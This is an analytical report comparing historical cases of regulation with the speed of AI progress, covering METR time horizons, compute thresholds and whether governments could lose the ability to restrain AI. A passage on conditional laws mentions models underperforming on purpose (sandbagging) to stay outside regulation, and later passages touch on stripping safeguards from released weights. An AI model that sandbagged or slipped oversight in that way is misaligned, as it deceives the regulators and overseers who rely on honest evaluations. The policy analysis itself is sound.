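The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require anyone to test a medicine for poison before selling it. Franklin Roosevelt's election in 1932 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a sympathetic government, according to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency's law. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement in June 1933. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, calls the five years and a day that followed a "campaign of attrition". Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. In his account, the bill's few committed supporters spent those years keeping others from removing the parts they considered essential.

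In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company had tested the product's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died within two months, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because it was named an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none.

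Roosevelt signed the new Act in June 1938. It required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. This requirement needed no new invention because laboratories already tested substances on animals. Diethylene glycol kills laboratory animals as well as people, so a simple feeding study would have shown that this product was dangerous. The article *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted animal testing in haste and that nobody had shown that such tests predict how humans will react, which may be a fair criticism of animal tests in general.

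#### Did the deaths cause the law?

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine a very common explanation of regulation, in which a tragedy reveals what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond. They list several supposed examples, from Upton Sinclair's exposure of meatpacking to the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide, and treat the link between tragedy and legislation as a claim that scholars repeat more often than they test.

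Saying that something "caused" a law could mean that it affected whether any law passed, when it passed, or what it contained, and the evidence differs for each. If Cavers is right, some law would likely have passed anyway.

The deaths probably affected the date. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937 but that Congress had stalled, and that the deaths hastened the final vote. The law passed about eight months after the first death, following more than four years of delay. However, the House had also been held up by a dispute over which agency should police drug advertising, which Congress settled in March 1938 by giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission. Because the two changes came so close together, nobody can be sure how much each affected the timing.

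The case for an effect on the bill's contents is stronger. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, sent Congress a report on the deaths. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from a medical defence organisation, says the report presented the deaths as avoidable and became the basis for redrafting the stalled bill. Officials used the episode to argue for review before sale, which closely fitted this disaster and which laboratories could carry out. They could instead have treated it as one careless company's crime, or as a reason for better labels.

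### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the best-known technology-forcing rule. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe the aim of such rules as making producers or users bear costs they now impose on others. The Act called for cuts of about 90% in three pollutants within five or six years. It did not specify what device carmakers should use (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016).

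The political window was wide open. Air pollution had become a national issue, President Richard Nixon and his likely Democratic challenger, Edmund Muskie, were competing to look tough on it, and the Senate passed its clean air bill 73 to 0. Carmakers objected strongly. *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry warnings by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign group, quotes testimony that manufacturers would be "forced to shut down".

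Inventors had been building catalytic converters for cars since the 1950s. These pass the exhaust over a metal that helps leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn to carbon dioxide and water. But lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, and nobody had shown that a converter could last for most of a car's life in ordinary use. Carmakers also had little reason to solve these problems, because a driver who paid for a converter would get almost none of the benefit.

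The deadlines slipped repeatedly. This table follows Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, and gives limits in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law | First deadline | Deadline after the 1977 amendments | Limit after the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 3.4 |
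| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981 | 1.0 |

If 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides represented a 90% cut, the starting point was about 4 grams, so the relaxed limit still required a cut of about 75%.

Nitrogen oxides were the hardest to control because making them harmless means removing oxygen, while burning leftover fuel and carbon monoxide means adding it. The first converters, which most new American cars had by 1975, only added oxygen. Three-way converters do both, but only if the engine keeps the mixture of air and fuel very close to an exact balance. That required an oxygen sensor and electronic controls, which became common in American cars around 1981.

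Regulators used the delays to learn what was technically possible. The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technical assessments and hearings that the EPA ran between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. These meant the agency did not have to take the carmakers' word, since catalyst manufacturers were doing much of the development and wanted to sell the result. The EPA also set interim limits for 1975 and required unleaded petrol for cars with converters, because the catalysts would otherwise have failed on the road.

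The converter might have arrived without the law, but there is evidence that the law helped. Lee and colleagues say their earlier research found that the regulation did drive innovation in emission control, though they use patents to measure innovation, and patents count inventive activity rather than working devices. The stronger argument is that the law guaranteed a market for a half-finished technology. Converters had existed for more than a decade before 1970 without carmakers fitting them to ordinary cars.

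### Chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in the other products and processes. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Lee and colleagues note that the replacement propellants and pumps turned out cheaper.

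CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont, the largest producer, studied substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. Chemists had already identified promising compounds, but the leading one, HFC-134a, still needed years of toxicity testing, a practical way to make it in bulk and new compressor lubricants. It would also cost several times as much as the chemical it replaced.

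In September 1986, about a year after scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont came out in support of international limits. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Its parties agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved the date to 1996.

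People who have studied the Montreal Protocol disagree about whether the substitutes or the political decision came first. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in their 1997 article *There's Money in the Air*, stress DuPont's commercial interest. The company was well placed to sell expensive substitutes, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. On this reading, readiness, or at least a lead over competitors, softened the opposition that had blocked a treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty set targets before the technology existed, and that companies invested because they were certain CFC sales would fall. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to expert panels that met after 1987. Engineers on these panels, who came from the industries that used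 CFCs, found ways to cut use much faster than governments had expected.

The dates support Benedick on refrigerants, because factories began making HFC-134a commercially only around 1990. But the cut agreed in 1987 was modest enough that countries could achieve a good part of it with measures they already knew. DuPont's research is perhaps the best evidence. It slowed when regulation seemed unlikely and sped up when regulation seemed likely, so expected regulation drove the technology. The prospect of a substitute then made it easier for DuPont to accept a limit. Over about 15 years, limits and substitutes each made the other more likely, so it may be a mistake to ask which came first.

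### Nuclear tests

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Underground nuclear tests were also the hardest to verify. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust around the world, which is how American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949. Underwater explosions make sounds that travel very far. An underground explosion produces mainly seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 listening posts, with inspectors to visit suspicious sites, could identify most underground explosions larger than about 5 kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). Within months, new American data suggested that the network would mistake many more earthquakes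 for possible tests than expected. Physicists also calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavern.

The dispute then narrowed to inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty required no inspections because it banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

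Verification does not explain why the Partial Test Ban Treaty was agreed in 1963 rather than earlier. Debris from atmospheric nuclear tests was already easy to detect in April 1959, when President Dwight Eisenhower offered a ban limited to the atmosphere and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused it. Khrushchev accepted much the same idea in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and his relations with China had broken down. The negotiators then needed less than two weeks to agree on the treaty.

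Verification does seem to explain why the treaty exempted underground tests, but politics could also explain it. The public was afraid of fallout, which underground tests mostly contain. American weapons laboratories and military chiefs wanted to keep testing, and the chiefs supported the treaty on condition that an active underground programme continued. The treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, which approved it 80 to 19. A complete ban might well have failed there, even if Khrushchev had agreed to all seven inspections.

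The history of nuclear test bans suggests that poor verification gave opponents of a complete ban their best argument in 1963, but that many of them had other reasons, which remained after verification improved. Seismology advanced greatly, and in 1996 countries began signing a treaty that banned all nuclear tests and provided for a worldwide monitoring network. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some opponents still said that other countries could cheat undetected, although better tools had weakened that objection. Others worried about keeping American weapons reliable without tests, a concern that those tools did not address.

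### Where the cases fall

The next table sorts the cases by whether a political window was open and whether the tools were ready, as in the two-by-two table of hypotheses. Several cases change position over time.

| Limit | Political window | Tools | Result | Hypotheses it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection, 1836–1837 | Shut | Test known, few inspectors | No law | Readiness decides, weakly |
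| Boiler inspection, 1838 | Open for a weak law | Test known, few inspectors | Law with no clear effect | None clearly |
| Boiler inspection, 1852 | Open | Ready | Working limit | None |
| Drug safety, 1933–1937 | Shut | Ready | No law | Readiness decides |
| Drug safety, 1938 | Open | Ready | Working limit | None |
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Open | Not ready | Working limit after 5 to 11 years | Readiness decides; both are needed |
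| CFCs, 1987 | Open | Partly ready | Working limit, later much stricter | The same two, more weakly |
| Atmospheric tests, 1959 | Shut | Ready | No treaty | Readiness decides |
| Underground tests, 1963 | Open for a partial ban | Not ready | Left out of the treaty | Political power decides, weakly |
| Underground tests, 1999 | Shut | Much improved | Senate rejected the treaty | Readiness decides |

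The cases count against the claim that readiness alone decides the timing. In three of the five, workable tools sat unused for years until a disaster or a change of mind removed an opponent. The claim that both readiness and a political window are needed fits better, but the car case is a serious problem for it, since Congress acted before the converter existed and got most of what it wanted. The limit began to work only once the converter existed, but that doesn't show the tool had to come first, because the law helped to bring it about.

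### Readiness sets the scope

Diplomacy determined the timing of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the state of seismology helped determine its scope. The 1938 US drug law followed a similar pattern. It required evidence that a drug was safe, which a laboratory could produce quickly, but not proof that it worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, even though the disaster concerned safety rather than effectiveness. By then researchers had an accepted method for testing effectiveness, the randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the drug. The earlier lack of a method was probably not the only reason for the delay, since drug companies had also resisted such a rule.

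A working limit can cover no more than the available technology allows. The boiler law of 1838 covered much less, because Congress would vote for inspection but not for a strict test.

A partial limit of this kind is possible only if lawmakers can separate what they can check from what they can't, and the people with the deciding votes think the partial limit is worth having. Nuclear tests were easy to separate, because an explosion is either underground or not.

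A partial limit also has drawbacks. After the partial nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out hundreds more explosions. Much of the public pressure for a complete ban disappeared along with the fallout. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can observe, such as very large data centres, might similarly push developers towards whatever it left out and satisfy the public too early.

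### When a rule creates the tool it needs

The cases of cars and CFCs suggest that a law can bring about the technology it depends on, but another rule from the same years, for the same carmakers, shows that it may not. In 1970 federal regulators ordered carmakers to protect front-seat passengers automatically, without relying on seat belts, by July 1973, and all passengers a year later. The regulators had airbags in mind, but airbags became compulsory in all new American cars only with the 1998 models.

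Missing technology can't fully explain the delay, because the industry had introduced airbag systems by 1973, according to Lee and colleagues. Gerard and Lave attribute the different results to how the agencies carried out the rules. The EPA could suspend the exhaust limits for one year, but any further delay required an Act of Congress, so carmakers had to expect that some version of the limits would arrive. The highway safety agency could postpone its own deadline, which made lobbying it more worthwhile. Later events fit this explanation. President Gerald Ford's transport secretary declined to require airbags, Jimmy Carter's restored the requirement, and Ronald Reagan's administration cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, and Congress required airbags by statute in 1991.

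Lee and colleagues object that this explanation does not examine the technology itself. Producing some cars with airbags is far easier than making reliable airbags for every model, which requires carmakers and their suppliers to redesign parts together. This is a fair point, but it also applies to converters.

The rule also had a measurement problem. It limited the injuries that a test dummy could suffer in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. In December 1972 an appeals court sent the rule back because the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results, whereas nobody had a comparable complaint about measuring carbon monoxide in grams.

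The boiler law of 1852 also had a smaller failure. Besides the pressure test, it required pieces of alloy that would melt and let steam escape if the boiler overheated. The Treasury promoted one patented version, the Evans safety guard, and by 1855 had put it on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt recounts that chemists working for the government struggled to make an alloy that melted at the right temperature. Ships' engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resented a device meant to override their control. The Treasury had given up on the guard by the early 1860s, while the pressure test became routine.

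| Rule | What it demanded | Measure of compliance | Who could delay it | Who stood to gain from the technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | A result | Grams per mile | EPA for a year, then only Congress | Catalyst manufacturers | Worked, several years late |
| CFCs, 1987 | A result | Tonnes produced and traded | Governments acting together | DuPont and other chemical companies | Worked, ahead of schedule |
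| Airbags, 1970 | A result, with one device in mind | A test dummy, disputed in court | The agency itself | Suppliers, but few carmakers | About 25 years late |
| Evans safety guard, after 1852 | In practice, one device | Melting point of an unreliable alloy | The Treasury | The inventor and his family | Abandoned |

In both successful cases, government required a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Lee and colleagues explain that this helps because companies can then use the cheapest method, including one that nobody has invented yet. Both cases also had a possible solution in view, a supplier who wanted to sell it, and a deadline that no single official could remove. With only four cases, and with these features mostly appearing together, it is impossible to say which mattered most. Lee and colleagues also warn that regulators who set a target without knowing a good deal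 about an industry's abilities may force it to develop something needlessly expensive that still doesn't work.

An agreed measure may be the hardest of these conditions to meet for AI. Engineers could already measure exhaust in 1970, and the Clean Air Act forced them to build a device that would lower the measured emissions. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. The Clean Air Act's success is good evidence that a deadline can produce a missing device, but the airbag rule is a closer precedent for a missing measure, because its regulators lost in court over their crash-test dummy before the first deadline arrived.

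## How fast AI changes compared with how fast rules are made

Carmakers met the 1970 exhaust limits years late, but the limits still suited the cars because engines in 1981 emitted the same pollutants as engines in 1970. AI rules may go out of date sooner, because the systems they cover can change a great deal while legislators are still debating the text. How outdated a rule becomes depends on how fast the technology changes and how long lawmaking takes.

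### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

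chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If β were 1, a value invented for illustration, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person up to 3 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

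Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these values.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |

The last range is wide because METR can find a model's limit only with tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Long tasks are also expensive to time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged set have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates.

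METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By late 2026 the usual figure was about four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

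Doubling times estimated over short periods are sensitive to individual measurements. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months apart, and the rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or about 7.5 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. Using the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 gives 5.6 months, and using the top gives 3.5 months.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs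 useful.

### Test scores and office work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone, because a computer can mark every task, no task involves dealing with other people, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism and calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work.

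Figures from inside the companies now allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

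The results look much worse if agents have to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for badly specified tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he finds that the gap is widening. If he is right, METR's curve overstates both what models can reliably do at work and how fast that is improving.

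The success rate that matters to a legislator depends on the harm. An employer can't easily replace a worker with an agent that fails half the time, but a hacker who can make a hundred attempts may need only one to work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by a roughly steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

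A steady rise in ECI points is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, a rise of 14 to 15 points a year means a doubling every 4 to 4.3 months, close to the usual figure. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both measures depend heavily on tests whose answers are easy to check.

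The steady pace applies to models that companies have released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That calculation includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump.

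The result calls for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR thinks growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. But if the acceleration is real, legislators who judge the technology by the products on sale are seeing older systems and slower progress than the companies see internally.

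### How long rules take

A federal bill has less than two years to pass before it lapses. The usual statistic, the number of days from introduction to signature, understates how long the process takes because it leaves out bills that die and earlier versions of those that pass. The Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, was signed in 2025, 123 days after it was introduced. But its sponsors had introduced a first version in June 2024, and websites had until May 2026, about 23 months after that, to set up a removal process.

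California's frontier AI law, SB 53, followed a similar timeline. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and the governor signed it 265 days later, on 29 September. Its predecessor, SB 1047, dates from February 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so about 23 months also passed between the first bill and the first legal duties.

Laws that leave the details to an agency take longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, more than five years later.

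### Doublings per policy cycle

If T is the length of a policy cycle and d is the doubling time, the horizon grows over the cycle by

growth = 2^(T ÷ d)

A quantity that doubles every 131 days doubles about 5.6 times during a two-year Congress (730 ÷ 131), growing by a factor of about 48 (2^5.6).

| Policy cycle | Length in days | Growth if d is 196 days | If d is 131 days | If d is four months |
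|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, introduction to signature | 265 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| One Congress | 730 | 13 | 48 | 64 |
| Average federal rule in the 2009 study | 1,461 | 175 | 2,300 | 4,100 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 1,929 | 920 | 27,000 | 59,000 |

If AI models can complete 12-hour tasks when a two-year Congress begins, by its end they would be able to complete tasks that take about four working weeks at the slowest rate of growth, or about 19 working weeks at the fastest.

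The lower rows mainly show how sensitive the formula is. Growth by a factor of 4,100 would turn a 12-hour horizon into about 25 years of full-time work, far longer than any task that humans have been timed on. The factor of 59,000 for the EU applies a recent growth rate to the whole cycle, though horizons were probably growing more slowly when it began.

These numbers don't measure risk. A model with a 64-fold longer horizon isn't 64 times as dangerous, and a law doesn't become 64 times as hard to write. Some dangers might appear suddenly at a certain level of ability, and others might never appear. The human times also come from people new to a project, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

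Equal multiples in time horizon may not be equal advances in AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. During the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, the time horizon rose 80-fold, from 30 seconds (GPT-3.5) to 40 minutes (o1). Much of that rise was between 2 and 30 minutes, so the same multiple during a future Congress would be a bigger change.

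The trend might also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts this will happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress at Anthropic, though METR said it was not confident of this.

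How much the horizon grows during a policy cycle depends on the ratio of the cycle's length to the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, lawmakers must finish within eight months to keep that growth to fourfold. If the doubling time falls to two months, they have four months. Lawmakers who can't move that fast can still choose rules that depend less on what the technology looks like when they vote.

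### Which rules go out of date

Compute thresholds have become outdated quickly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) uses SB 1047 as an example. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the assumption that more training computation produces a more capable model. At about the time the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Such a model also improves when it uses more computation while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

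Counting the operations has become harder too. Training after the first, general stage used to take about 1% of the total, but by 2025 observers put it at 10% to 20%. A regulator now has to decide whether to count the computation that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. If models learn continuously while customers use them, it may become impossible to separate training from use. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer each of these questions, but that states would answer them differently and companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

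A fixed threshold can also cover too much and too little at once. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross 10^26 operations, and small firms take on duties meant for the leaders. Meanwhile, newer models reach previously covered capabilities while staying under the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, if a model needed $100 million of computing, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold, a developer could match it a year later for about $10 million, and the bill would not cover the new model.

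If a law takes effect once a model passes a set score on a named benchmark, that benchmark could stop being a useful measure before the end of the Congress that passed the law. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and had to warn about the ceiling of its test 14 months later, even though it had added harder tasks in between.

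Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, doubts that such conditional laws would work. If the trigger is vague, such as the opinion of an expert panel, companies can't tell when it applies. If it is specific, developers can train towards it, and could even have a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging) to stay outside the law. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing until later.

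In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another common measure, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text it hasn't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although nearly three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came after the first stage of training, the only stage perplexity measures. A perplexity limit written in 2023 would have missed the reasoning models, just as a compute threshold could.

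| Rule depends on | What makes it out of date | Probable life |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a named benchmark | Models reach the top of the scale, or developers train for the test | A year or two |
| Training computation or its cost | New training methods and cheaper computing | A few years, less without updates |
| A company's total AI spending | Rising budgets, and cheap development by small firms | Longer, with occasional updates |
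| Harm that has occurred | New kinds of harm that the definition omits | Longest |

The lifetimes are rough judgements based on the cases above, and the last two are partly guesses because no such rule has yet been in force for frontier AI for long.

#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to the company instead. The law would apply to a firm once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, and the duties would cover everything the firm did, including work that never produced a product. American law already treats banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American firms at the frontier.

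The Hugging Face break-in, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover, shows the advantage of placing duties on companies. A duty on OpenAI to control its agents would apply to both released and unreleased models, however OpenAI had trained them. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach with its tiers based on revenue and spending.

But spending is also a proxy, and it works only while dangerous capabilities are expensive. If costs keep falling at Ball's rate of tenfold a year, a small company could match an earlier frontier model while spending far less than the threshold. Company-based rules therefore suit risks that appear first at the frontier much better than risks that persist after a capability becomes cheap.

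Requirements to report serious incidents should stay useful longest, because deaths and financial losses mean the same thing whichever technique caused them. Leicht favours reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, which he says don't depend on a technical paradigm, but he thinks they are far too small for the problem. The European Union first aimed the AI Act at particular uses, added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, and then had to adjust those rules when reasoning models arrived. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive rules.

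This gives supporters of limits an awkward choice, because the measures that take longest to go out of date are mostly the weaker ones, such as publication and reporting. A licence must specify what the applicant has to prove, and that will change with the models. The pace of change also complicates technical readiness, which in the historical cases looked like something regulators acquire and then keep. Leicht also thinks political windows sometimes widen to fit an attractive and workable proposal, which would mean that supporters can change the politics by designing better proposals as well as wait for it to change.

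### Whether governments could lose the ability to act

Legislatures can correct out-of-date definitions. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may later want to restrain AI development and find it difficult or even impossible, which would be a more serious problem. He wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Unlike Kingdon's window, which depends on what legislators are willing to adopt, Barnett's depends on what governments are technically able to do.

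Barnett names the spread of hardware as one likely pathway. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies own most of the sites that hold them. Governments can find and inspect these sites. If many more owners in many more countries acquire enough chips, a limit would need the consent of more governments and many more inspectors. This change would be slow. It might also be partly reversible, because chips wear out and become outdated, so controls on new ones would gradually have some effect.

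Another pathway is better algorithms. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, roughly in line with Ball's estimate. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 after one year and about 6 × 10^24 after two. To stop anyone from building it, inspectors would then have to watch computing sites a sixteenth of the size, and there are many more of those. Governments can't undo this progress, because researchers will still know the methods.

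The release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be the fastest of Barnett's pathways, because one company's decision could put that model beyond control in a day. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anybody can copy them, and no regulator can collect the copies. Ball notes that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computation.

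Barnett thinks nobody may recognise the point of no return when it comes, because researchers understand AI development poorly. He therefore recommends acting early, with measures that impose relatively small burdens now and keep stronger restraint possible later. *Radical Optionality* supports part of this for a different reason. It argues that governments need a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so waiting for the uncertainty to clear may leave them too little time.

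The algorithmic argument applies most strongly to a ban on reaching a fixed capability, since that capability takes less and less computation to reach. It applies less to limits on dominant developers, who will probably keep using the most computation and remain easy to find. A licensing system for five companies could keep working despite a great deal of algorithmic progress, though it would do less and less about other developers.

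Another weakness of arguing from an unknown point of no return is that the argument can justify haste at any date. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists the risks of restraint, which could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments, and provoke a backlash. Progress could also build up behind a limit and hit an unprepared society when the limit ends. The essay still favours trying hard to be able to restrain AI. Its objections apply mainly to imposing restraint, and much less to cheap preparations such as keeping records of where large numbers of chips are.

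### Faster evidence and faster institutions

The growth formula treats T as fixed, but rapid progress might shorten it. When models improve faster, they cause incidents sooner, such as the one that prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, and evaluators have more to report. OpenAI now publishes success rates for its own research agents, and METR has examined unreleased models inside Anthropic. Officials didn't have these kinds of evidence when California passed SB 53.

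Evidence may not lead to action. The studies of financial crises found no clear tendency for democracies to reform after one, and even after an alarming incident, the filibuster and the veto can still block legislation. Leicht worries that the visible effects of AI may lag so far behind its abilities that the alarm comes too late. The heavy cuts to METR's Anthropic report also make action harder, because legislators can't weigh evidence that a company has removed.

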